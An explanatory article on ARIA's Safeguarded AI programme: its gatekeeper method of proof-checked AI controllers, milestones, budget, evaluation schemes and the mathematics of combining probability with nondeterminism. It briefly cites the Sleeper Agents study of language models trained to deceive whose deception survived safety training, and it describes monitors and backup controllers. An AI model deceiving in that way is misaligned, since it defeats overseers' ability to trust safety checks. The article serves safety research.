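# The technical milestones of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

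## The programme and the method it set out to prove

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science. It started in 2024 and runs to the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that an AI system can run something like a power grid under a mathematical guarantee of safety. *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (The Next Web, 2024) reported that ARIA compared the safety standard it wanted to those of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the work in November 2025 and published a rewritten plan in May 2026. Most of the programme's milestones still come from the 2024 plan and are hard to understand without the method behind it.

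Parliament created ARIA with the ARIA Act 2022. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sponsors the agency but does not choose its research. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA sets its own portfolio of programmes, and people with the relevant technical expertise allocate money to projects. The agreement also allows ARIA to back research with a high risk of failure if the possible benefits are large.

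The Programme Director matters most in this arrangement. ARIA's *How we're working* says a director first defines an "opportunity space", an area that looks ripe for breakthroughs, then formulates a programme with a focused objective within it, and then picks a portfolio of projects. The post usually lasts three years, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* says the term is deliberately short, to push directors to cut projects that aren't working and put more behind the promising ones. ARIA took the model from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Creators, ARIA's word for the researchers and teams it funds, therefore work under a director who sets their technical goals and can redirect them midway. Experts review each programme, but the director keeps "creative control", according to ARIA's *Looking beyond what exists today to the breakthroughs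 we’ll need tomorrow*. An ARIA programme therefore depends to an unusual degree on one person's judgement, and it can change quickly when that person's views change.

The Programme Director was David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, he spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee trustworthy AI. In February 2024 he published the programme thesis, which sets out what the programme aims to show and how. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, joined as Scientific Director that August. His own research agenda, "Cautious Scientist AI", aims to find efficient ways to get high-assurance guarantees that an AI system won't take harmful actions. ARIA described this agenda as closely aligned with the programme in *Yoshua Bengio joins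 Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024). Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, has since succeeded Dalrymple as Programme Director.

### Why testing looked insufficient

AI companies mostly check their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) in two ways. In an evaluation, or "eval", the tester gives the model a finite list of prompts, samples its answers, estimates how often they are unsafe, and approves the model if the rate falls below some threshold. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the company releases the model if they find nothing unsafe.

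Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, granted that such techniques bring incremental benefits, but argued that while an eval can show that a problem exists, finding none is very weak evidence about all the prompts nobody tried. Users also build "scaffolding", software that calls a model repeatedly in complicated loops, and there are even more possible scaffolds than possible prompts. Red-teamers can be more inventive than a fixed list of prompts, but their number is limited and they can't try everything either. Dalrymple added that current techniques had proved unreliable even in combination, citing *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to deceive and found that the deception survived safety training.

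What he wanted was a statement of a different logical form:

for every starting condition C in the family I, P(the system's trajectory from C is unsafe) ≤ p%

A trajectory is the sequence of states that the system and its surroundings pass through. Only a proof can establish this statement for every member of a family I that may be infinite, because an eval averages over a finite sample, however large.

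This is an advantage, but the guarantee doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to include in the family I, much as an eval doesn't cover prompts that nobody tried. The difference is that I is written down, so other people can inspect it and argue about what is missing.

### The gatekeeper method, on a power grid

Dalrymple called the proposed arrangement the "gatekeeper". Under it, an AI system goes into service only after a proof that it is safe enough has been checked. One of his example applications was real-time electricity dispatch, where a controller has to keep matching supply to demand as the wind drops or a line fails.

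The work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the part of reality in which the AI will act, including what is uncertain about it. For a power grid, it would cover quantities such as power flows and the charge in each battery, and the rules for how they change. Grid engineers would write it with help from copies of a frontier AI model fine-tuned for the job, which could pull parameters out of spreadsheets and technical drawings or extract equations from scientific papers. These assistants propose changes as patches, as programmers do with code, and humans review every patch. The mathematics has to represent both uncertainty that has probabilities attached, such as tomorrow's wind, and uncertainty that doesn't, such as which line a saboteur might cut.

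Next, the people with a stake in the grid agree on a specification, a formal statement of what must or must not happen in the world model. This is often a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple's sample specification requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. This condition applies to the world rather than to the controller's outputs. A rule about inputs and outputs alone can express some useful properties, such as resistance to maliciously altered inputs, but it can't express "no blackout at the hospital" because it doesn't describe the hospital.

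A variant of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then adapts a frontier model into a controller that is good at the task and easy to reason about. Another fine-tuned model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification from every starting condition in the family. If the search finds conditions in which the controller fails, the training loop can add them as examples and train the controller again.

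A successful search yields a proof certificate, which is evidence that the system meets its specification. A small trusted program can check this certificate. The method relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. Similarly, finding the factors of a huge number is hard, but anyone can multiply them together to confirm the answer. The checker should be simple enough for people to understand and verify. If it rejects the certificate, it returns an error message or a counterexample, and the controller stays off the grid. If it accepts the certificate, the operator may deploy only that controller.

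The most attractive feature of the design is that nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. In Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow, the models that help write the world model stay at roughly human level, while those behind the controller and the proof search may be "strongly superhuman". Presumably this is because people must be able to follow and audit the first group's work, and a checker verifies the other models' output.

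The checker cannot confirm that the world model is right. If the engineers left out a way for transformers to fail, the proof would remain valid but the grid could still black out. Dalrymple acknowledged this dependence. He called the models a "root of trust" that teams of humans must audit, so he wanted a modelling language that both people and machines can read. As a further safeguard, he planned for monitoring software to compare incoming data with the world model while the controller is running and flag any mismatch. In one design, a verifier checks before each action that a simpler backup controller could still very likely return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If that check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. It may run the grid less efficiently because it is designed only to be verifiably safe.

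The word "gatekeeper" causes some confusion because Dalrymple used it both for this whole workflow and for "a targeted AI" that understands the consequences of another AI's actions. Press coverage adopted the second meaning. But in his workflow, the final yes or no comes from the proof checker, which is an ordinary small program.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Bengio and others, describes the wider family of such methods. Each method has a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof certificate for the AI system relative to the other two. The ARIA programme is one attempt to build such a method. The paper also ranks kinds of verification by strength, and ARIA soon used the ranking to loosen its own requirements. A revised *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) widened the machine-learning work beyond strict proofs to include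 estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided they incorporate adversarial training. Under such a guarantee, the estimate of risk approaches the true value as computation grows, but there is no firm bound on the error when computation stops, so the guarantee is much weaker than the proof in the grid example. Dalrymple made the change because he was unsure that full proofs would be feasible, and the two approaches were to run in parallel.

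### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple acknowledged that most people considered guarantees of this kind impossible, or too slow and costly to be worth having. He split that scepticism into three claims and assigned each part of the programme one to disprove.

The theory and platform work was meant to counter the claim that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The theory researchers would supply the mathematics for world models, specifications and certificates, and software teams would turn it into a platform. Together they were to demonstrate a tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians describe their own systems and combine models from different fields. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model should change the demand for power in a grid model.

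The machine-learning work was meant to answer the objection that, even if specification is possible, an AI system trained to provably satisfy a specification would lose out economically to one without that requirement. The work was to produce a learned controller for "a complex system of significance", with verifiable limits on the probability of harm. The controller also had to outperform uncertified rivals and be more resilient to adverse events, though only in simulation.

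The applications work had to counter the claim that even if such systems existed, "no one would really use them" because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. A simulation can't settle this, so the demonstration required an organisation to keep a safeguarded system in production use.

ARIA originally numbered these parts TA1, TA2 and TA3, for "technical area". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), version 2.0 of the thesis, reused "TA2" for applications, so the plain names are less ambiguous.

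Each claim after the first assumes the one before it, so the demonstrations build on one another, and the applications teams were meant to use what the other parts of the programme produced. Dalrymple nonetheless held that success with any one of them would make the programme valuable, and that success with all three would show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". The claim about all three is a stretch. He wanted application areas that science already understands in principle and whose behaviour is reasonably predictable, where the difficulty is mainly the number of components. That is a sensible way to pick a first test, but a certified grid controller would refute the sceptics only about grids and similar systems. It would leave fairly open whether anyone can write a usable world model for an AI agent that deals with people all day.

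### What counts as a milestone

People use "milestone" for several different commitments in a programme like this, and a fair judgement of progress depends on keeping them apart.

A demonstration aim is a result that ARIA said the programme would show by its end, with no intermediate date. ARIA can therefore abandon such an aim, but can't strictly be late with it before the programme closes. The tool, the simulated controller and the production deployment are all demonstration aims. So is Dalrymple's overall goal of a proof of concept that improves on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations, in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

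A dated deliverable is an output that a published ARIA document says is due by a given month or year. Outsiders can check these most easily because they only need to see whether the output appeared by that date.

A go/no-go decision is a fixed review after which a single project continues, changes or closes. Under ARIA's standard contract, the *Research Contract Agreement* (2024), each project has a list of agreed outputs and is reviewed at set intervals. After a review, ARIA may continue the work as planned, raise or lower the budget, redefine the outputs, require remedial work or terminate the contract. Between reviews, it may also suspend payment if it reasonably judges progress unsatisfactory, and the contract ends automatically if the suspension lasts two months. Because ARIA can redefine the outputs, a project that met all of them may have met a different list from the one it started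 with. ARIA also tells its Creators that it celebrates failure as "a learning or pivot".

Funding calls had decision points of this sort built in. For the platform software, Dalrymple planned to pay one or two organisations to work out the requirements, with a much larger award to follow if that went well. For machine learning, ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals for one large award. (Dalrymple also wrote of "go/no-go decisions" by stakeholders on whether to deploy or release a system. Those belong to the gatekeeper method and have no bearing on whether a project keeps its funding.)

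Go/no-go decisions are also the hardest of these commitments for outsiders to follow. ARIA must publish the recipients of its programme funding, except where national security is at stake, but the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it. Members of the public can use the Act to request information that DSIT holds, but it gives them no right to ask ARIA how a project did at its last review.

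## The published timetable, the money and the decision points

The programme's published timetable consists of five dated deliverables. Dalrymple listed them in the April 2025 call for a machine-learning organisation, in a question about how applicants would divide their budget, computing power and staff over 2026 and 2027. Applicants could not answer it without knowing when the other teams would finish their work. Dalrymple repeated the list unchanged in the second machine-learning call, in June 2025.

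| Due | Deliverable | What had to come first |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation signs off the initial requirements for the platform and its interfaces | ARIA chooses and funds that organisation |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications work to two to four areas, each to become a full product | The first round of applications projects reports its results |
| September 2026 | The theory teams hand over a full specification of the programme's language | The theory teams agree on one language |
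| August/September 2027 | The platform and interface teams finish their software and pass its maintenance to the machine-learning organisation | The language specification arrives |
| End of 2027 | The applications teams deliver deployable products or real pilot deployments | Usable tools exist |

The language in the September 2026 entry is a common notation for world models, safety specifications and proofs.

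The list has no entry for the machine-learning work. Applicants had to propose their own technical milestones and agree them with ARIA at the start of the project, so the programme's largest award had no public dates between its start around the beginning of 2026 and its end in late 2027. Two of the five deliverables depended on the machine-learning organisation. It had to approve the requirements in May 2026, when it might have been a non-profit only five months old, and it was to maintain the code from autumn 2027. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work in November 2025, so neither could happen as written.

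Ammann's May 2026 thesis keeps the end of 2027 as the programme's closing date but neither repeats nor withdraws the five deliverables. It is unclear whether ARIA still considers the remaining dates binding.

### How the dates depend on one another

The schedule for the theory work had no slack. In the April 2024 theory call, Dalrymple planned to fund a first phase until September 2025 and a second until September 2026. The second phase was to produce a single "dissertation-length" definition of the language, with one team as lead author. The definition was due in the month the funding ended, but other people had to build software from it. Programmers usually find the gaps and contradictions in a specification when they start to implement it, and by then the theorists' funding would have run out.

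The platform dates come from the February 2025 call, in which Dalrymple planned to start in early June 2025 and allowed 27 months for the platform and 30 for the interfaces. That start date put the 12-month review in June 2026, a month after the requirements were due and about three months before the language specification was due.

The first of these intervals makes sense, since reviewers could read requirements that the users had already approved. The second is more awkward, because ARIA had to decide whether to pay for another 15 to 18 months of software work before anyone had finished defining what to build. The order wasn't absurd, since drafts were presumably circulating and Dalrymple expected some requirements to emerge only during the work. But if the theorists had failed to agree on one language, ARIA might have found out only after committing most of the platform money.

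The programmers would then have had 11 or 12 months to implement the full language. A three-month delay in the specification would have cut that time by about a quarter.

The platform contracts end in early September 2027, in line with the stated completion date. The interface contracts run until early December, about three months later. The extra time may have been meant for helping the applications teams, who had to deliver by the end of December.

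In the August 2024 applications call, Dalrymple expected to fund first-phase projects until the end of March 2026 and to choose the second-phase projects in "early 2026". By April 2025, that selection had moved to July 2026, leaving at least three months between the end of the first-phase contracts and the decision. ARIA could extend the contracts to cover the gap, because its official notice for the call allowed it to add money, scope and time to any contract.

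The chosen applications teams would have begun about two months before the language specification existed, and would have received the finished platform three or four months before their deadline. Dalrymple had planned for them to work with prototypes in the meantime. Even so, any delay in the theory or platform work would have left them less time, because they could not extend their work past the programme's closing date.

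The last deliverable is also weaker than its aim. The applications work set out to show that people would use safeguarded AI, and Dalrymple called actual operational use by 2028 a "stretch goal". The timetable required only "deployable products or real pilot deployments", so a finished product that no customer ever installed would have met the requirement without showing that anyone wanted it.

### The budget by part

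ARIA announced the funding one call at a time between April 2024 and June 2025. The social-science work in the table is research on how people should agree on acceptable risks and govern the resulting systems.

| Part | First phase or sole award | Second phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5m | £1.9m (estimate) | £5.4m |
| Platform and interfaces | £14.2m | none | £14.2m |
| Social science | £3.4m | £1.0m | £4.4m |
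| Machine learning | £1.0m | £18.0m | £19.0m |
| Applications | £5.4m | £8.4m | £13.8m |
| All parts | £27.5m | £29.3m | £56.8m |

This leaves £2.2m of the £59m unassigned, or £2.4m if the second applications phase is counted at £8.2m instead of £8.4m. Dalrymple's applications call gives the higher figure in its summary and the lower one in a later section. The social-science figures come from the October 2024 call, in which Dalrymple expected to invite second-phase proposals around late 2026. ARIA's official notice for that call also gives £3.4m over 18 months, while its notice for the applications call states no sum. Events, advisers and smaller awards could easily account for the remainder, so the calls and the headline figure are broadly consistent.

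These figures are all ceilings or estimates, and ARIA may have spent less. ARIA lists its actual awards in its records of contracts and grants above £25,000, which it updates every three months. For example, ARIA (2025) records an April 2025 award to the AI & Democracy Foundation, and ARIA (2026) records a six-month grant of £186,017 to the research group Timaeus in February 2026.

ARIA planned to spend a third of the money on machine learning and less than a tenth on theory. But Dalrymple wrote in the theory call that the programme was starting with theory because most of its thesis depended on whether that work made progress. It is good practice to spend a little on the most uncertain part before spending a lot on the rest, but the platform contracts began before the theorists had produced the language, which partly undid this advantage. ARIA could still change course cheaply in most of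 the programme, because a little over half of the planned money was for second phases.

It did so in 2025 and 2026. Ammann wrote that ARIA had moved the £18m for machine learning into tooling, her term for the combined theory, platform, interface and social-science work. The same month, ARIA offered £20m for cybersecurity applications. In November 2026, ARIA's funding page still listed the total as £59m.

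These figures don't add up if every part reached its ceiling. The first phases and the second theory phase come to £29.4m. Adding £18m for tooling and £20m for cybersecurity gives £67.4m, which is £8.4m more than the £59m total. Earlier projects may have cost less than their ceilings, the increase for tooling may have been smaller than £18m, or ARIA may not expect to spend the whole £20m. Ammann described tooling as "fully funded" and said some applications money was still unallocated, but she published no new breakdown by part, so the table describes the plan as it stood before the cancellation.

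### Reviews, renewals and reports

For most of the programme, ARIA paid for a short first phase and made teams compete for second-phase funding. In the theory work, Dalrymple planned to decide on that funding in March 2025. He expected to sign the first contracts by early September 2024, so some teams would have had only about six months to produce results. If the second phase went ahead, first-phase teams had to submit new proposals, and outsiders could apply too. The applications work followed the same pattern, with about ten first-phase teams due to compete with newcomers for two to four places.

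The machine-learning award had the strictest requirements. Dalrymple required applicants to show that other funders had conditionally promised at least £3.6m, a fifth of ARIA's own contribution. Teams that had received no first-phase money could still apply, and ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody if it did not have enough confidence in any proposal.

In the February 2025 call for the platform and interfaces, Dalrymple dropped the earlier plan to pay for the requirements first and instead offered three to six teams funding for the full 27 or 30 months, with a go/no-go decision after 12 months. By then, a platform team had to show that it could work out and define everything the software needed to do, and an interface team had to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. ARIA could expand a project that passed, and planned to close one only if it saw no viable way forward.

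The longer contract helped teams recruit, which mattered because Dalrymple expected some of them to hire staff after they had started. It also made stopping harder, because closing a project that already employs people takes more resolve than declining to fund a new one. Dalrymple set no numerical pass mark, so the decision depended on ARIA's judgement of whether the requirements were good enough.

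Between these decisions, every team had to send ARIA quarterly reports on progress and costs, which the calls describe as "light touch". The platform and interface teams also had quarterly milestones, which they drafted in their applications and revised with ARIA. They wrote fuller reports on a few important ones. Continued funding depended on meeting all these milestones, along with any others agreed later with ARIA as the programme's priorities changed. Such reports can reveal a delay or an overspend fairly early, but they are a weaker check on the quality of the work because each team writes its own.

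The 2026 cybersecurity projects run on a much faster cycle. Under ARIA's call, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, and independent attackers then spend a week trying to break it. In the eighth week, the team studies the attackers' report and picks its next target, which ARIA has to approve. Choosing targets one cycle at a time lets ARIA raise its ambitions as AI improves, but it also means outsiders have no long-term list of targets they could use to judge whether a team is late.

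### How ARIA meant to judge success

Dalrymple asked each theory team to choose a problem "plausibly critical" to the common language and to propose its own test of success. His example was a proof that a mathematical construction had three properties. Each team also had to estimate how long it would need to settle the question if the answer was yes. It also had to state several criteria precise enough that a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) could in principle represent them.

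These success criteria are hard to fudge, because a proof either establishes the three properties or it doesn't. But they give teams a reason to pick problems they already know they can solve. Dalrymple tried to counter this by asking teams how their projects differed from the research they would have done without ARIA, and by settling the scope during contract negotiations. A team that found its problem badly posed could switch to another after discussing it with him. A bigger weakness is that ten or more teams could all meet their own criteria and still produce pieces that didn't fit together.

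ARIA planned to survey all the programme's Creators in confidence twice a year about one another's work. For each theory team, it wanted to know whether other theory teams were using its results, whether it was using theirs, how collaborative its peers found it, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about its work. Dalrymple wrote that these measures together were an attempt to approximate each team's "Shapley value".

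The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way to divide the credit for a joint result. Imagine the teams joining a project one at a time, and note how much each adds to its value on arrival. A team's contribution usually depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival. For n teams, with v(S) as the value that a group S could achieve on its own, team i's share is:

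φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(i and the teams before it) − v(the teams before it)]

Suppose team A designs a language for world models and team B works out how to check proofs written in it. A's work alone would give the programme a 20% chance of success. B's work alone would give it none, because there would be nothing to check. Together they would give it a 60% chance. If A arrives first, it adds 20 percentage points and B then adds 40. If B arrives first, it adds nothing and A then adds 60. The averages are:

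φ(A) = (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 points

φ(B) = (40 + 0) / 2 = 20 points

The shares add up to the full 60. B gets a third of the credit even though its work is useless alone, so the idea appeals to someone building a common language from many partial results.

A survey can only approximate the Shapley value very roughly. An exact calculation needs the value that every possible group of teams would have achieved, and the planned 10 to 16 theory awards would give between 1,024 and 65,536 groups. Nobody can observe more than one of them. The survey instead measures use and reputation, which can differ from the Shapley value in predictable ways.

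If two teams solve the same problem and either solution would do, each deserves half the credit, but their colleagues might use and praise both, so both would look indispensable. A team that proves a popular approach cannot work may save the programme a year, but it would get too little credit because nobody builds on its output. Work that is ahead of its time would also score badly, because the other teams have no use for it yet.

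The teams also had an incentive to rate each other harshly, because they were competing for less money. The estimated budget for the second theory phase was just over half that of the first. Confidentiality protects honest critics from resentment, but it doesn't remove this incentive.

Still, the survey addressed Dalrymple's worry that mathematical modelling had split into groups that didn't know one another's abstractions, because its questions rewarded teams for learning them. It was a sensible way to encourage collaboration but would have been a fairly unreliable basis for dividing up the second-phase money. Dalrymple also hoped for more objective numbers later, such as how many of the applications teams' test problems a method could handle, though he called these speculative.

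ARIA planned to judge the software mainly through its users. Dalrymple said the platform would succeed if it met the concrete requirements of the theory and machine-learning teams. For the interfaces, Creators across the programme would review each feature's relevance, usefulness and performance.

But the platform teams were helping to write the requirements that ARIA would later hold them to. A modest list is easier to satisfy, so careful sign-off mattered a great deal, and the cancellation removed the organisation that was supposed to provide it. The users were also mostly other researchers in the programme. Some applications teams came from industry and could speak for engineers, but good reviews from colleagues wouldn't show that a grid operator with no ties to ARIA could use the tools.

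Dalrymple's test for the social scientists was the vaguest. He defined success as the ability to shape how safeguarded systems are designed and deployed, both during the programme and after it. Their contracts lasted at most 18 months, so ARIA could not observe most of that influence before the projects ended and had to rely on the criteria it agreed with each team.

For the first applications phase, Dalrymple looked for projects with test problems of increasing difficulty, access to data, knowledge of what customers need, ways to evaluate a controller, and a credible route to deployment. These are sensible things to check before spending £8m. He also considered how well a project fitted the tools emerging elsewhere in the programme. That made a successful demonstration more likely, but it also favoured problems that suited the method. A success would therefore be weaker evidence that the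 method works on other problems.

Dalrymple set the most demanding measure for the machine-learning proposals. Applicants had to choose quantitative metrics for each technical objective, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed on them, and predict how the results would change over two years, allowing for both their own work and general progress in AI. Such a forecast helps reviewers separate a team's contribution from improvements in the underlying models. ARIA cancelled the award before it could use this measure to judge a project.

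## A common language for world models

The theory teams' main task was to write the "dissertation-length" definition of the programme's common language. In the April 2024 theory call, Dalrymple wanted people, and later AI systems, to use this language for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. ARIA was to choose a lead author when it reviewed the first phase, and the lead author would combine the other teams' results. In August 2026, ARIA still called the document an "intended output".

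Such a definition needs a syntax and a semantics. The syntax specifies what people can write, including operators for combining small models into large ones and a format that software can store and compare. The semantics specifies what each expression means mathematically, so that an engineer and a proof checker can't interpret the same model differently.

Every other part of the programme depended on this language, as Dalrymple explained in *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), his account of a workshop in Birmingham that March. Engineers already have languages, such as Modelica, for "digital twins", computer models that track a real machine or building. Dalrymple thought these languages couldn't adequately express probabilistic models or record changes to them, let alone hold proofs about neural controllers.

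Dalrymple asked the theorists for a "meta-ontology", a framework in which other people can write ontologies, which are descriptions of the kinds of things that exist and how they relate. Differential equations are one example, since they can describe a pendulum or an epidemic but aren't specific to either. He didn't want the theorists to write an ontology themselves, and cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that the world's complexity is endless and that researchers shouldn't build their own simple picture of it into their systems. In May 2026, Ammann kept this aim and argued that hard-coding any single modelling language would limit the possible applications too early.

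### What the language had to cover

The call has a long list of model types. They fall into a few families, shown here with examples from a power grid.

| Family | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Quantities that change continuously | The grid's frequency falls after a power station trips |
| Markov processes | Moves between states, with chances that depend only on the present state | A transformer goes from healthy to worn to failed |
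| Petri nets | Events that use up some items and produce others | Repair crews and spare parts move between jobs |
| Hybrid systems | Continuous change with sudden switches | Power flows shift when a breaker opens |
| Probabilistic programs and graphical models | Programs that make random draws, and networks of causes and effects | A forecast of tomorrow's wind |

Large language models also appear on the list, as a kind of probabilistic program.

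Specialists already have good notations for each family, so much of the difficulty is in joining them. Dalrymple wanted three ways to join models. A model could switch between alternative modes, such as normal and emergency running. Two systems could run side by side with matching values at their shared boundary, such as the power flowing between two regional grids. Or one system's behaviour could set another's parameters, as the weather sets the output of a wind farm. He called it critical that these work for different kinds of model, so that a Petri net of repair crews could be joined to differential equations for the lines they repair.

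The language also had to express relations between models. One model may simulate another exactly, approximate it with a known limit on the error, or be a coarse-graining of it, meaning a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the detailed one and perhaps some others. Coarse-grainings are especially useful for safety because a proof that nothing bad happens in the simple model also holds for the detailed one.

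The language also had to support version control. If an engineer corrects the model of one battery, software should be able to update the model of the whole grid without rebuilding it, and the old proof should need only a correspondingly small repair. The language also had to handle a neural network with about 100 million parameters and allow reasoning about its internal structure. Dalrymple said he cared more about how briefly the language could describe a system than about how fast a computer could work with the description.

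This list is hard to use as a checklist because much of it is phrased as what the language "could" or "should" do, and Dalrymple asked for many of the model types, "if not all". A document that covered half of the list well might count as a success, but the call doesn't indicate which items matter most.

### Probability and plain ignorance

World models also had to combine probability with nondeterminism, which is uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, such as a saboteur's choice of target. This is often called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Dalrymple also wanted to allow for partiality, where a process may never produce a result.

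When probabilities are unknown, treating every possibility as equally likely can give different answers to the same question. Suppose engineers know only that a component's chance of failing on any given day lies between 1% and 3%. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the average is 2%. They could just as well describe the range as an average time between failures of 33 to 100 days. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, the average daily rate is about 1.6%. The engineers know nothing that favours either number. Dalrymple made the general point in his 2024 thesis that some spaces of possibilities come with no probabilities attached, and not even a natural meaning for "equally likely".

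He suggested credal sets as a starting point. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. For the component, it contains every distribution in which the daily chance of failure is some p between 0.01 and 0.03. If failures on different days are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten days is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

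At the two ends of the range this gives:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26.3%

So the ten-day chance is between about 9.6% and 26.3%. The range is the same if the daily chance changes from day to day within its limits, because the worst case is still 3% every day.

Suppose that a specification allows a ten-day risk of at most 20%. An engineer who used the midpoint of 2% would calculate a risk of 18.3% and approve the component. With the credal set, the component fails, because some of the distributions that fit the evidence exceed the limit. Dalrymple intended this result. Following a suggestion by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, he required a limit on harm to hold for every model in a class, because using a single set of probabilities assumes more knowledge than anyone has. This cautious approach can also exclude good components. If the true rate is 1%, the proof requirement has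 rejected a component that meets the limit, and the engineers have to collect more data to narrow the range.

### Why the two kinds clash

If someone picks heads or tails before a fair coin toss, they have a 50% chance of matching it, however they pick. If they pick after seeing the coin, they can match it always or never, so the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. The order of an unpredictable pick and a fair toss therefore determines whether we can know the chance of a match.

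That is reasonable if the person can see the coin, but it causes a problem when the unknown has nothing to do with the random event. Suppose a model includes a random storm and the unknown condition of some circuit breakers, which were already faulty or sound when the supplier shipped them, long before the storm. The order in which the modeller writes these down should not affect the result, but in the usual mathematics of credal sets it does. If the breakers come second, the calculation allows their condition to vary with the storm, just as the late picker's choice varies with the coin.

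Theorists of programming languages describe such things with monads. A monad is a set of rules for chaining steps that do something besides returning a plain value, such as making a random draw. It is commutative if two steps that don't use each other's results can swap places without changing the outcome. This matters for world models because engineers like to draw systems as boxes and wires. A drawing shows how parts are connected but not the order of unconnected parts, so without commutativity it may be ambiguous.

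There are good commutative monads for probability alone and for nondeterminism alone, but combining the two is much harder. *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism* (2020) models the mixture with sets of distributions. In *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (2020), Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli constructed a monad that also handles partiality. Vanessa Kosoy, whose AI safety research ARIA now funds, and Alexander Appel had independently found much the same structure. Dalrymple listed these results as a starting point, but the monads aren't commutative, which he called "very inconvenient". His thesis left open whether a variant with named variables could be commutative.

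A short argument shows why nobody can simply demand commutativity. Write t ⊕ u for "t or u, and nobody knows which", and t + u for "t or u, on a fair toss". Three assumptions look harmless: a choice between two identical options changes nothing, the order in which someone lists the options doesn't matter, and the two kinds of choice commute. Together they give:

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u)

= (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t)

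= (t + u) ⊕ (u + t)

= (t + u) ⊕ (t + u)

= t + u

The unknown choice has turned into a fair toss, so the mathematics has invented a probability of 50% out of pure ignorance.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) avoided this in *Compositional imprecise probability* by giving every unknown choice a name. A name stands for one fact, however often it appears in the model. A model with n yes-or-no unknowns becomes a table with up to 2^n rows, one for each combination of answers, and each row holds an ordinary probability distribution. The credal set consists of all weighted averages of these distributions. Someone who swaps the two options of a named choice has to record the swap, so the second line of the argument above no longer follows.

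In the coin example, a pick with a single name is the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it matches half the time in either order. To describe someone who sees the coin, the modeller gives the pick one name after heads and another after tails, and the chance of a match can again range from 0% to 100%. The modeller therefore has to say what the chooser can know, which the older method leaves out.

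Naming can also give tighter bounds. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit line A or line B, and the line it hits fails only if its breaker is faulty. If both breakers come from the same batch, the two lines always face the same risk of failure, either zero or 50%. The older method doesn't record that the breakers share a batch, so it also allows a 50% risk for line A with none for line B. A rule that limits the difference in risk between two districts could then reject a fair grid. Liell-Cock and Staton proved that their bounds are never looser than the older ones. They also proved that simplifying the scheme by treating more models as equivalent would either lose part of what makes it composable or confuse different credal sets.

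This is the clearest answer to any of the thesis's open questions on modelling, but it covers only models with finitely many outcomes and no loops. Dalrymple also wanted models with infinitely many possible states and processes that might never finish. Liell-Cock and Staton left open how to update such a model statistically as data come in.

The theory grants did not pay for the main idea either. In his report on the March 2024 workshop, where Staton gave a talk on the subject, Dalrymple wrote that the programme's community had found a commutative monad in the past few months. The theory call opened a month later, and the University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* page dates Staton's ARIA-funded project from October 2024 to September 2026. The paper does list the programme among its funders, and Liell-Cock and Staton thank people they met at ARIA's workshops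 for useful discussions. Most of the credit therefore belongs to the workshops, a very cheap part of the programme.

### The bet on category theory

Dalrymple expected the common language to come from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things fit together. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. It has a rule for joining arrows, so that an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C combine into one from A to C. The rules don't specify what the objects are, so a theorem about joining arrows can apply to circuits, computer programs and epidemics.

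Dalrymple's model for success was Edgar Codd's work on databases. In 1970, Codd proposed a way to organise data around the mathematics of relations, and the query language SQL grew out of it. Dalrymple hoped that category theory could do as much for uncertain knowledge. In 2026, Ammann was still betting on category theory and still comparing it to Codd's work. She argued that circuits, Petri nets and the syntax trees of computer programs are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one framework can represent them all.

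Dalrymple chose the guests for the March 2024 workshop to form a group "centred in applied category theory", so their consensus in its favour is weak evidence that it was the right choice. But the call was open to other approaches. Category theory or its tools appear in the titles of about nine of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's list, and several of the others come from formal verification. Dalrymple also knew that most engineers would find the mathematics forbidding, so he invited makers of videos and tutorials to apply for theory funding to explain it.

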